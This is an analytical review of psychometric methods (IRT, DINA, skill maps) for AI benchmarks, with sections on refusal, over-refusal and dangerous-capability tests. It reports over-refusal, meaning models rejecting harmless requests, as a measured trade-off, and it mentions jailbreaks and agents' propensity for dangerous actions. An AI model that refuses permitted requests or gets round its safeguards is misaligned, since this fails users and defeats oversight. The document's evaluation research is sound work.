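Averaged over problems, models that the method classed as having every required skill passed only 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. If an analyst gives a model a 50% chance of having the skills for a problem and the model then fails, that chance falls only to 36%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to the difficulty of the problems, and the problems with the lowest scores did have the highest slip rates. This explanation is possible because DINA has no separate measure of difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the map still omits required skills. That error produced a slip rate of 0.45 in the physics example, close to the 0.47 here. The average slip rate is consistent with either explanation.

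Each model's average mastery across the 28 skills had a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence for the method, since a mastery estimate that disagreed with accuracy would be suspicious. It also means the average adds almost nothing to accuracy, which anyone can calculate without a map, so any new information must be in the differences between skills.

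Some differences between model families look informative. DeepSeek models averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations, while Qwen models were strong on nearly every skill. Liu and colleagues did not check whether these profiles predict answers to new problems better than overall accuracy or accuracy within each of the seven official topics.

Comparisons between model families also need care. LLaMA-2 models had a mean accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 12% to 16% for three later LLaMA generations. The filter may have contributed to this odd result, since it removed models that scored below 5% and would have kept only the strongest descendants of an older base model.

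### A hundred skills and a fixed map

SkillEval, by Arda and colleagues, covers more ground: 3,811 models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, science and instruction following. Its map comes from the language model's skill lists, merged into 100 skills, and most of the sampled entries satisfied human annotators. The answers never change this map. They serve only to estimate abilities, through a neural network of this form:

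P(pass) = F(discrimination × (ability − difficulty), for each skill in the item's row)

Ability and difficulty each range from 0 to 1 for every skill. F is a network built so that more ability never lowers the chance of passing. A second, simpler component predicts an item's difficulty and discrimination from its text, so SkillEval can make predictions for items no model has answered.

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times with different random starting points. For a given skill, the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. The correlation was about 0 for IRTNet, a network that gives each model between 232 and 1,024 abilities without names or a map.

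Part of the reason is that unnamed abilities have no fixed meaning. A network can store a model's algebra and geometry abilities, or their average and difference, and make the same predictions either way. But when Arda and colleagues rotated the results of one run to match another as closely as possible, IRTNet's correlations rose only to between 0.10 and 0.43, so its runs differed in more than their choice of axes.

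A fixed map prevents this by tying each ability to the same set of items in every run, but even a wrong map would do that. Suppose someone assigned the 9,523 items to 100 columns at random and gave the columns names like "algebra". An analyst who calculated each model's accuracy in every column would get the same numbers each time, a correlation of 1. A network retrained on that map would probably also give very stable results. The 0.96 shows that SkillEval's results are reproducible, which an evaluator needs, but it is not evidence that a column measures the skill it is named after.

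Prediction is a better test because a wrong map should make predictions less accurate. The table shows each method's AUC, which measures how well it separated passes from failures. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Items seen in training | Unseen items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRT with one ability | 0.862 | cannot predict |
| IRTNet, 1,024 abilities | 0.817 | 0.754 |
| SkillEval, 100 skills | 0.817 | 0.722 |

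The unconstrained network predicts unseen items better than SkillEval does. Arda and colleagues explain that SkillEval predicts each item using only the skills in that item's row of the map, so errors in the map directly affect its predictions. They accept the lower accuracy on unseen items because SkillEval is better at comparing models within a benchmark. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, its predicted scores correlated with the real ones at 0.966, compared with 0.718 for a version of IRTNet.

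In the top row, a model with a single ability beat both of the others on items it had seen. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model learns each item's difficulty directly from the answers and the other two don't. Still, the result suggests that knowing how hard an item is matters more than knowing which skills it needs.

An experiment with 200 new models supports the same conclusion. When SkillEval gave every new model the same average profile, its AUC for predicting a typical model's answers was 0.682. When it estimated each model's own profile from all 7,618 available answers, the AUC was 0.693. The individual profiles did improve predictions of overall scores, reducing the average error on a benchmark from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

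### Looking for a shuffled map

The most direct way to find out what a map of items to skills contributes is to shuffle it, retrain everything and see what gets worse. Arda and colleagues ran a similar test without retraining. They checked how well a model's trained ability in a skill predicted its accuracy on unseen items assigned to that skill, then shuffled the assignments within each benchmark and checked again. They held various kinds of accuracy constant to remove the effect of some models being better at everything.

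| Held constant | Correlation with the real assignments | Correlation with shuffled assignments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

In the first row, more than half of the correlation remains after shuffling, because the shuffled items stay in their own benchmark and a skill found mostly in IFEval still predicts accuracy on IFEval. Holding each benchmark's accuracy constant removes that effect, and the real assignments still have a modest advantage over the shuffled ones. The map therefore contains information beyond which of the five benchmarks each item comes from.

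Most of that information comes from the subtasks into which several of the benchmarks already divide their items, such as puzzles about who is lying. The last row shows that almost none of it remains once the analysis accounts for accuracy on these subtasks. The language model saw each item's subtask when it listed the skills, and many of the 100 skills may be little more than new names for existing subtasks. These figures also cover only the 41 skills with at least ten unseen items.

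Changing the number of skills from 50 to 500 left the AUC between 0.716 and 0.721, which suggests that the details of the skill map matter little for fit. Arda and colleagues see this as robustness, which is useful to people who use the tool. But it also means that fit is little help in checking whether a map is right, because very different maps predict about equally well.

The other result comes from training SkillEval on three benchmarks and testing it on the remaining two, IFEval and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. The AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Fourteen of the skills in IFEval had no training items, but 77% of IFEval's items involved only skills that had some. If a column measured the same skill in every benchmark, those items should have been predictable. But badly predicted difficulties could also explain the failure, so it doesn't show that the columns measure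 different skills in different benchmarks.

The map does better when there is a known difference to detect. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. Fourteen of the 100 skills differed clearly between the two groups. Eleven were higher in the trained versions, and most of those were instruction-following skills. A randomly shuffled map would be unlikely to show this pattern, but the result only separates broad kinds of task and doesn't check individual rows of the map.

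SkillEval's data also show that no single rule for combining skills fits every item. The table gives the pass rates for two of them.

| Item | Both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a series of book trades | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing to a word limit, with dialogue in Urdu | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The first item roughly fits DINA's assumptions, because models do well on it only if they can track both events and trades. On the second item, models that can keep to a word limit pass almost every time, whether or not they have the Urdu skill. A DINA map that required both skills would be wrong for the second item, even though both appear in the instructions.

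### Forty-one models and 35 abilities

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a similar neural network to estimate 35 mathematical abilities of 41 models. A language model mapped the benchmark items to abilities, and experts checked a random 10% of its work. The researchers estimated each ability separately on three benchmarks. For the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, the median correlation between estimates from different benchmarks was 0.66.

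Agreement between benchmarks is stronger evidence than agreement between training runs because the benchmarks use different items. But models that are good at one kind of mathematics tend to be good at most other kinds, so two randomly chosen sets of mathematics problems would also rank 41 models in a similar order. The researchers did not remove this effect of overall ability.

The researchers also predicted answers to unseen items, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.89, compared with 0.50 for a standard one-ability model. That baseline could not have scored higher, because the researchers calculated AUC separately for each AI model and gave all unseen items the same difficulty, so the baseline predicted that a given AI model had the same chance of passing each one. Their own method distinguishes unseen items only by their rows in the map, so the result shows that the rows contain information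 about which items models pass. Some of that information may be about difficulty, since a map that sorted items into easy and hard groups and labelled them "arithmetic" and "critical reasoning" would also beat the baseline.

### How AI models differ from human test-takers

Psychometricians developed their methods for tests with many people and few items, but AI evaluators often have few models and many items. A textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab lists a response matrix with 38 models and 800 items for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Another matrix, for the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, has 128 rows and 89 items. Each row is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, so some of the model's apparent skill may come from the scaffold.

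Setti and Feuerstahler, in *Bayesian Model Averaging of (a)symmetric IRT Models in Small Samples*, give a rough guide from human testing of about 100 test-takers for IRT with one parameter per item, 200 or more for two, and at least 1,000 for three or four. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the answers of 12 models, so each item's parameters depend on at most 12 passes and failures. Their estimates were fairly stable when they refitted the method to random subsets of the items, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95, but the same 12 models answered every subset, and a different 12 might have given different results.

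Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested this kind of analysis on simulated answers. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and ran 18,000 conditions with three IRT models and four estimation tools, including a network of the type Zhou and colleagues proposed. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or abilities were not normally distributed. The abilities of AI models are often skewed or clustered. The simulations did not involve a skill map, and a method that also estimates one has to estimate even more from the same answers.

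An analyst can check a response matrix before fitting a statistical model to it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses the average of 4p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate of an item or a model, and requires it to be at least 0.3. The formula gives 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. A benchmark on which every item had a pass rate of 9% would just qualify. The paper also limits how often answers may contradict a single ranking of models and items. This limit makes sense for IRT with one ability, but those contradictions are useful for checking a skill map, because without them no model would be unexpectedly good at one thing and bad at another.

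AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Arda and colleagues cite an analysis of about 5,000 models in which one factor explained 79% of the variation across six benchmarks. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that such a factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns instead used a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities. This removed the dominant factor and gave better predictions for benchmarks that were not used to fit the statistical model.

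In Arda and colleagues' data, 55 of the 3,811 models had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, meaning that SkillEval predicted they would pass more than half of those items. Of these 55 models, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. To test whether a dice problem also requires the divisibility rules, an analyst needs models with the first skill but not the second, and the data include only three. A large leaderboard doesn't help if nearly all of its models have the wrong combination of skills.

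Nor are thousands of models thousands of independent test-takers. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, and they may share training data, memorised solutions and habits. The methods here treat each model's answers as separate evidence once its abilities are known. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this could matter:

effective number = number of models / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

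If the 2,765 models in the MATH study came in groups of 50 related models whose answers to a given problem correlated at 0.3, their answers would give an estimate of the pass rate on that problem about as precise as one from 176 unrelated models. The group size and correlation are invented, and the true figures could be better or worse. But four failures are enough to add a skill to a row, and all four could easily come from copies of the same model.

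Shared ancestry can also create columns that describe a family of models instead of a skill. If one developer trained on many geometry solutions from a particular website, its models would pass the matching problems together, and an algorithm could add this pattern to the map as a new column. Arda and colleagues searched five model families separately for pairs of skills where models with one usually have the other, but not the reverse. For any two families, only 9% to 31% of the pairs found in either appeared in both. An evaluator could test for this problem by estimating the map without one family and checking whether it still predicts that family's answers.

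Related models are more useful when they differ in a known way. For example, the base and instruction-tuned models in each of the 81 pairs share most of the features that could differ between unrelated models. An evaluator could go further and train one copy of a model on a single skill, then see which items it newly passes. Arda and colleagues suggest such experiments to test whether one skill depends on another, and the same design would test whether an item requires the skill on its label.

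## Response data from AI models on safety benchmarks

On many safety benchmarks, an AI model passes an item by refusing a harmful request, and the latent skill is supposed to be a tendency to refuse such requests. HarmBench, published in 2024, is one such benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how models respond to HarmBench.

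The audit took its data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of the five contain harmful requests, but on three of those, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left too little variation to analyse. The audit therefore used the fourth, HarmBench, which had an average pass rate of 67%. The analysis covers 81 models and 398 items. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the audit counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

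HarmBench sorts its items by type of request and by subject. In the first scheme, 199 standard items are direct requests for something harmful, 99 contextual items put the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 items are requests for copyrighted text. The second scheme divides the items into seven harm domains, such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm. The copyright items form their own group in both schemes. Either scheme can serve as a skill map with a single 1 in every row.

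### Predicting hidden answers

Stewart and colleagues hid a random 20% of the answers, fitted IRT models to the rest, and checked how well each one predicted the hidden answers. They did this with five different random splits. Their main measure was log-loss:

log-loss = the average, over all hidden answers, of −ln(the probability that the IRT model gave to the actual result)

Lower log-loss is better. If an IRT model gives a pass a probability of 90%, its log-loss is 0.11 when the AI model passes and 2.30 when it fails, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.69, and predicting the average pass rate every time would score about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical (geometric average) probability.

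| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One factor, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unlabelled factors | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three factors, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven factors, by harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

A factor is a continuous latent skill, so each factor corresponds to a column of the skill map. The best one-factor model gave every item its own difficulty, discrimination (how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability) and minimum pass rate. It could have accounted for copyright items if they differed from the others only in how hard they were to refuse. The three-factor model still predicted better in all five splits.

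The factors are correlated but distinct. Standard and contextual refusal correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated at 0.451 with standard refusal and 0.603 with contextual refusal. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs because whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics may pass an item asking for them even if it doesn't refuse.

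They then removed the copyright items and fitted new models to the rest. A model with one factor had a log-loss of 0.293, and a model with separate factors for standard and contextual items had a log-loss of 0.278. The second model did better in all five splits, but the improvement was less than a quarter of that in the full benchmark, so the copyright items probably accounted for much of the original improvement. Stewart and colleagues say that some structure remains but that this does not establish two distinct attributes. The remaining difference could, for example, reflect how well models notice a harmful request inside a long text.

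The exact size of the original gap is uncertain because one of the fits looks wrong. A one-factor model with a separate discrimination for each item scored 0.470, much worse than the 0.330 of a simpler model in which all items discriminate equally. The first model includes the simpler one as a special case, so it should fit the training answers at least as well, but the paper's information criteria imply that it fitted them much worse. The software probably missed the best solution, and it may have done so to a lesser degree for the model that scored 0.322. The versions with equal discrimination are less prone to this problem because they have fewer parameters. They show nearly the same contrast (0.330 with one factor, 0.263 with three), so a single factor still looks inadequate.

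The choice between the two maps is much less clear. Their log-losses differ by 0.003, but each varied by about 0.006 from split to split. Stewart and colleagues prefer the map by request type because it needs 1,039 estimated quantities instead of 1,363 and does better on criteria that penalise complexity. That is a reason to use the simpler map, but it is little evidence that the items have request type in common. The two maps are the same for the copyright items and differ only on the other 298.

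Both maps also allow only one skill per item. Refusing a request about chemical weapons inside a long scenario could depend on both the subject and the scenario, but the researchers did not fit a map with columns for both. They also did not compare their maps with randomly shuffled ones.

### Matching models from different developers

If an item measures only the tendency to refuse, two AI models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass it, whoever built them. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning for cases where equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of passing an item. Such a difference suggests that the item requires something the map leaves out, and that one group has more of it.

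Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated overall refusal and compared the two groups' odds of passing each item within each band. For example, if six of eight OpenAI models in a band pass an item, their odds are 3 to 1. If two of four Anthropic models pass, their odds are even, and the odds ratio is 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method pools these ratios across the bands.

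To decide how extreme a ratio had to be to flag an item, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer made no difference. They set the strict cutoff so that the most extreme item exceeded it in only 5% of the simulations. They also calculated a separate, more lenient cutoff for each item. These lenient cutoffs would flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance.

| Models matched on | Flagged, strict cutoff | Flagged, lenient cutoffs |
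| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall refusal | 13 | 94 |
| Refusal within the item's request type | 1 | 50 |

The drop from 13 to 1 suggests that most of the apparent developer differences came from mixing several behaviours in one score. The lenient counts fall less steeply, and 50 is still more than twice the number expected by chance. Matching within harm domains left two strict flags, both for cybercrime items.

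Stewart and colleagues caution that the drop does not prove the differences were an artefact of the single score. The narrower ability estimates come from the same items that are under test, so using them can hide real differences between developers. Suppose one developer trained its models specifically not to reproduce copyrighted text. These models would pass copyright items more often than other models with equal overall refusal, and the method would flag those items. If the method instead compared them with models equally good at refusing copyright requests, the flags would disappear even though the difference was real.

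A difference in average scores between two groups of models is not enough to get an item flagged. Models available only through their developers passed 78% of items and openly downloadable models passed 51%, yet the strict cutoff flagged no items in that comparison.

### How far the audit reaches

The pool is small and many of its models are related, which may exaggerate the differences between the two developers. Some entries are variants of one another, such as Claude models with and without extended thinking.

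Two IBM models appear both with and without a separate safety filter, so some of the passes may be due to the filter. The problem is more extreme in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because moderation software blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. Those scores describe the service a customer gets but don't measure whether the model itself would refuse.

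The language models that graded the responses could also have affected the factors. For example, if they graded requests for copyrighted text more leniently than other requests, that difference could look like a separate skill. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring system, so their result applies to HELM's version of the benchmark.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts in ten languages and 18 harm categories, and found that refusal was mainly one-dimensional. The largest eigenvalue of the answers, which measures how much variation the leading dimension accounts for, was 7.37 times the second largest, well above their minimum of 3. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio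 was 3.31, which they call borderline.

The two studies may not conflict, because a dominant first dimension does not rule out others. Three equally weighted factors with the correlations that Stewart and colleagues found would have a ratio of about 3.9, so they would also pass the test. The 61 configurations also came from only 16 base models, most run at four randomness settings. Agreement among such similar configurations is weak evidence that harm categories would correlate in a more varied pool.

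### Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

Another way to check a label is to compare whole benchmarks. In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed that tests of the same attribute should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other attributes (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues applied this idea in their September 2026 study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the better models and four whose rankings depended on answer formatting, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

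Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others meant to measure the same thing.

But apart from summarisation, two capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly, on average, as two with the same label. This may be because "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks require much the same skills, or because developers improve reasoning and knowledge together. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so their analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

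Refusal was easier to distinguish from over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly at avoiding over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which estimated one ability per benchmark for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench correlated strongly with another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench (0.89), and both had correlations of about −0.7 with a test of answering harmless requests. They therefore named the shared factor "refusal strictness". A high HarmBench score may partly reflect a tendency to refuse anything suspicious, whether or not the model recognises real harm.

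In that study, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. The other two factors were "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". The contextual harm factor depends mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching answers for set phrases. The factor might therefore reflect the scoring method more than a kind of harm.

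Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they divided formats into two groups, those graded by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-response refusal benchmarks. The results barely changed when they replaced the default grader on four benchmarks with another language model, but both graders might share a bias.

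They also tested individual labels. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Several recent model releases, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

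Most of these results held when the researchers analysed the older and newer halves of the models separately. The difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger in the newer half (0.38) than in the older half (0.21).

### Safety scores that track general capability

BBQ is an example of a wider problem that Ren, Basart and colleagues documented in *Safetywashing* (July 2024). They combined a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. They calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, with the safety benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer. Their main results came from 26 chat models. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability.

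| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting misuse | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's views | −0.67 |

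A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. More capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well on HarmBench, which suggests that the benchmark was not simply measuring capability. The two BBQ rows show that parts of the same benchmark can give opposite results.

A high correlation with general ability does not prove that the items require it. Developers who build stronger models might also do more safety training, so ability and safety scores would rise together even if the items measured only safety. A high correlation is still a reason for caution, because a developer could raise such a score by making a model more capable and then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

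Later tests found that the link between safety scores and capability depends on the benchmark, the metric and the models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, found only a weak correlation between that tendency and a popular ranking of general capability. Desai and colleagues found that, regardless of direction, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to get worse safety scores.

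*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. Among the first nine models tested, the correlation with accuracy on safe records was 0.85. A model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models on R-Judge's headline metric.

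Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After allowing for general knowledge, it correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test. This is good evidence that both measure harmful compliance, although the plausible range was wide (0.17 to 0.97). But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on a science test, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, and the score does not distinguish between refusing a task and trying but failing.

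Small pools of models can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. With seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's safe records and safety on AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of them showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

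### The case for a single score

A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure just one attribute. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition. The signs don't have to rise and fall together, because they are combined for a purpose and not because they are thought to have one cause. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. Their finding that HarmBench has several dimensions doesn't count against using this kind of composite.

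The ranking still depends on how much weight each behaviour gets. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's items and so a quarter of its score. A model that passes every copyright item and 60% of the rest would score about 70%, and so would a model that passes 40% of the copyright items and 80% of the rest. But the first model fails twice as many of the non-copyright items. A buyer worried mainly about copyright would prefer the first model, and one worried about cybercrime would probably prefer the second.

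*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Only 38% of the benchmarks base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues also criticise HarmBench for combining very different harms into one rate. They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that their designers already knew about, so even a well-weighted average may leave out important risks.

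Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often users make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests, about twice the rate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the expected number of failures was about six times as high for hateful requests as for self-harm. This weighting treats every failure as equally serious, so an evaluator who cares about rare but catastrophic requests would also have to weight failures by severity.

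## Item audits and experiments on dangerous-capability benchmarks

Dangerous-capability benchmarks test whether an AI model is able to help with a harmful request, usually in biology or cybersecurity, while refusal benchmarks test whether it agrees to. Developers consult dangerous-capability scores when they decide how strongly to protect a model, so it matters whether the items require the expertise in the benchmark's name or skills that are easier to acquire.

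### The benchmarks and their skill labels

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. Academics and technical consultants first drew up threat models of the stages of a biological, chemical or cyber attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

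Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or forms part of it. Using a WMDP score to measure dangerous knowledge therefore assumes that the items require this less dangerous knowledge and that models with it also have the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

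The researchers tested the second assumption with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two language models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the relevant knowledge from the models. This is encouraging, but both sets came from the same writing process and had the same format, so a model that was good at guessing the answers to one set would probably be good at guessing the other.

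The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens. Biosecurity experts chose the HPCT's pathogens for their potential use in weapons, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new language model's results on both tests.

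Both tests list several statements per item, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 22.2% on the VCT, while people without biology training scored 5.1% with internet access but no AI. The items evidently require something that experts have and most other people lack, which could be practical experience, textbook knowledge or just the vocabulary.

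These percentages understate what the test-takers knew, because passing an item required judging every statement in it correctly. Items of this type in the study had four to ten statements. If an item has six, a test-taker who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only 26% of such items. On the same assumptions, the experts' score corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly and the novices' score to about 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

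VCT scores in different reports can also measure different skills. The Beam evaluation left out 172 of the 279 items because they require images, so its score does not measure the ability to read a photograph of a failed experiment. The report warns against treating the result as a score on the full test.

LAB-Bench, from 2024, covers practical research tasks in biology, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, spotting errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has more than 1,900 tasks. Contracted experts who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote most of the questions about scientific literature. They had to make sure that answering each question required its particular source, so that nobody could use a paper's main text to answer a question about one of its figures. Reviewers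 then checked this. Few benchmark authors ask their writers to consider what answering an item requires.

LABBench2 also asks about each of 101 figures in three ways, which amounts to a small skill map:

| What the model receives | Read the figure | Find the figure in the paper | Find the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The figure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole paper | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the question | 1 | 1 | 1 |

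Each row adds one skill, so the drop in accuracy from one version to the next estimates how often a model fails for lack of that skill. The comparison between the two benchmarks is less informative. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, but LABBench2 has different questions, mostly abandons the multiple-choice format and gives models less convenient material. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

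*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a cybersecurity benchmark of 40 tasks taken from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve a secret string. The tasks fall into six categories, including cryptography and web security. The researchers added intermediate questions and describe the tasks as effective proxies for real hacking skills.

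The main evidence concerns task difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, no model working without guidance solved a task that had taken that team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. Those models are long out of date. The result suggests that people and models struggled with the same tasks, but they could have struggled for different reasons.

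The intermediate questions are of limited use for finding those reasons because they are not independent of one another. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o failed the second of five questions and then passed the last three. The wording of the third question gives away the answer to the second, so passing the later questions doesn't show that the model could have got that far without help.

### Questions that models can answer without seeing them

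In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 public biology questions but left out the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, while random guessing would score 25%. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because the training data of the best-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models got the same 405 questions right (32% of the total). If each model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the questions, the three would have shared about 179. Some questions are therefore much easier to guess than others, and the same ones are easy for different models.

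O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 questions as shortcuts and made the other 868 into a "robust" version of the benchmark. The published scores imply that the three models averaged about 30% on those 868 without seeing the questions, so most of the advantage is gone. Some guessable questions probably remain, because the filter removed only those that all three models got right.

Several small models scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower on the robust set than on the full set, and lower still without answer options. In the test without options, the researchers used 1,076 questions and compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each of the four answers separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full set, 65% on the robust set and 46% without options.

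The format can also change whether one model seems to know more than another. Gemma-3 4B scored 52% on the robust set, nine points more than a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained, but both scored 36% on questions without answer options. The two sets of questions only partly overlap, so the comparison is not exact. But it suggests that Gemma's lead came largely from being better at choosing among options, a skill that WMDP's list of topics does not include.

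### Removing biology from the training data

Whether a model can guess an item and whether the item requires biology are separate questions. Correlations among ordinary models can't settle the second, because models that know more virology also tend to be better at reasoning. An experimenter can avoid the problem by training models in the same way except for one ingredient:

effect on an item = pass rate with the ingredient − pass rate without it

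If an item requires a particular skill, removing that skill from a model should lower its pass rate on the item, provided the model has the other skills the item requires. If the item doesn't require the skill, the pass rate should stay about the same. Removing a skill also creates unusual combinations of skills that a leaderboard lacks, such as a model with normal reasoning ability but almost no knowledge of virology.

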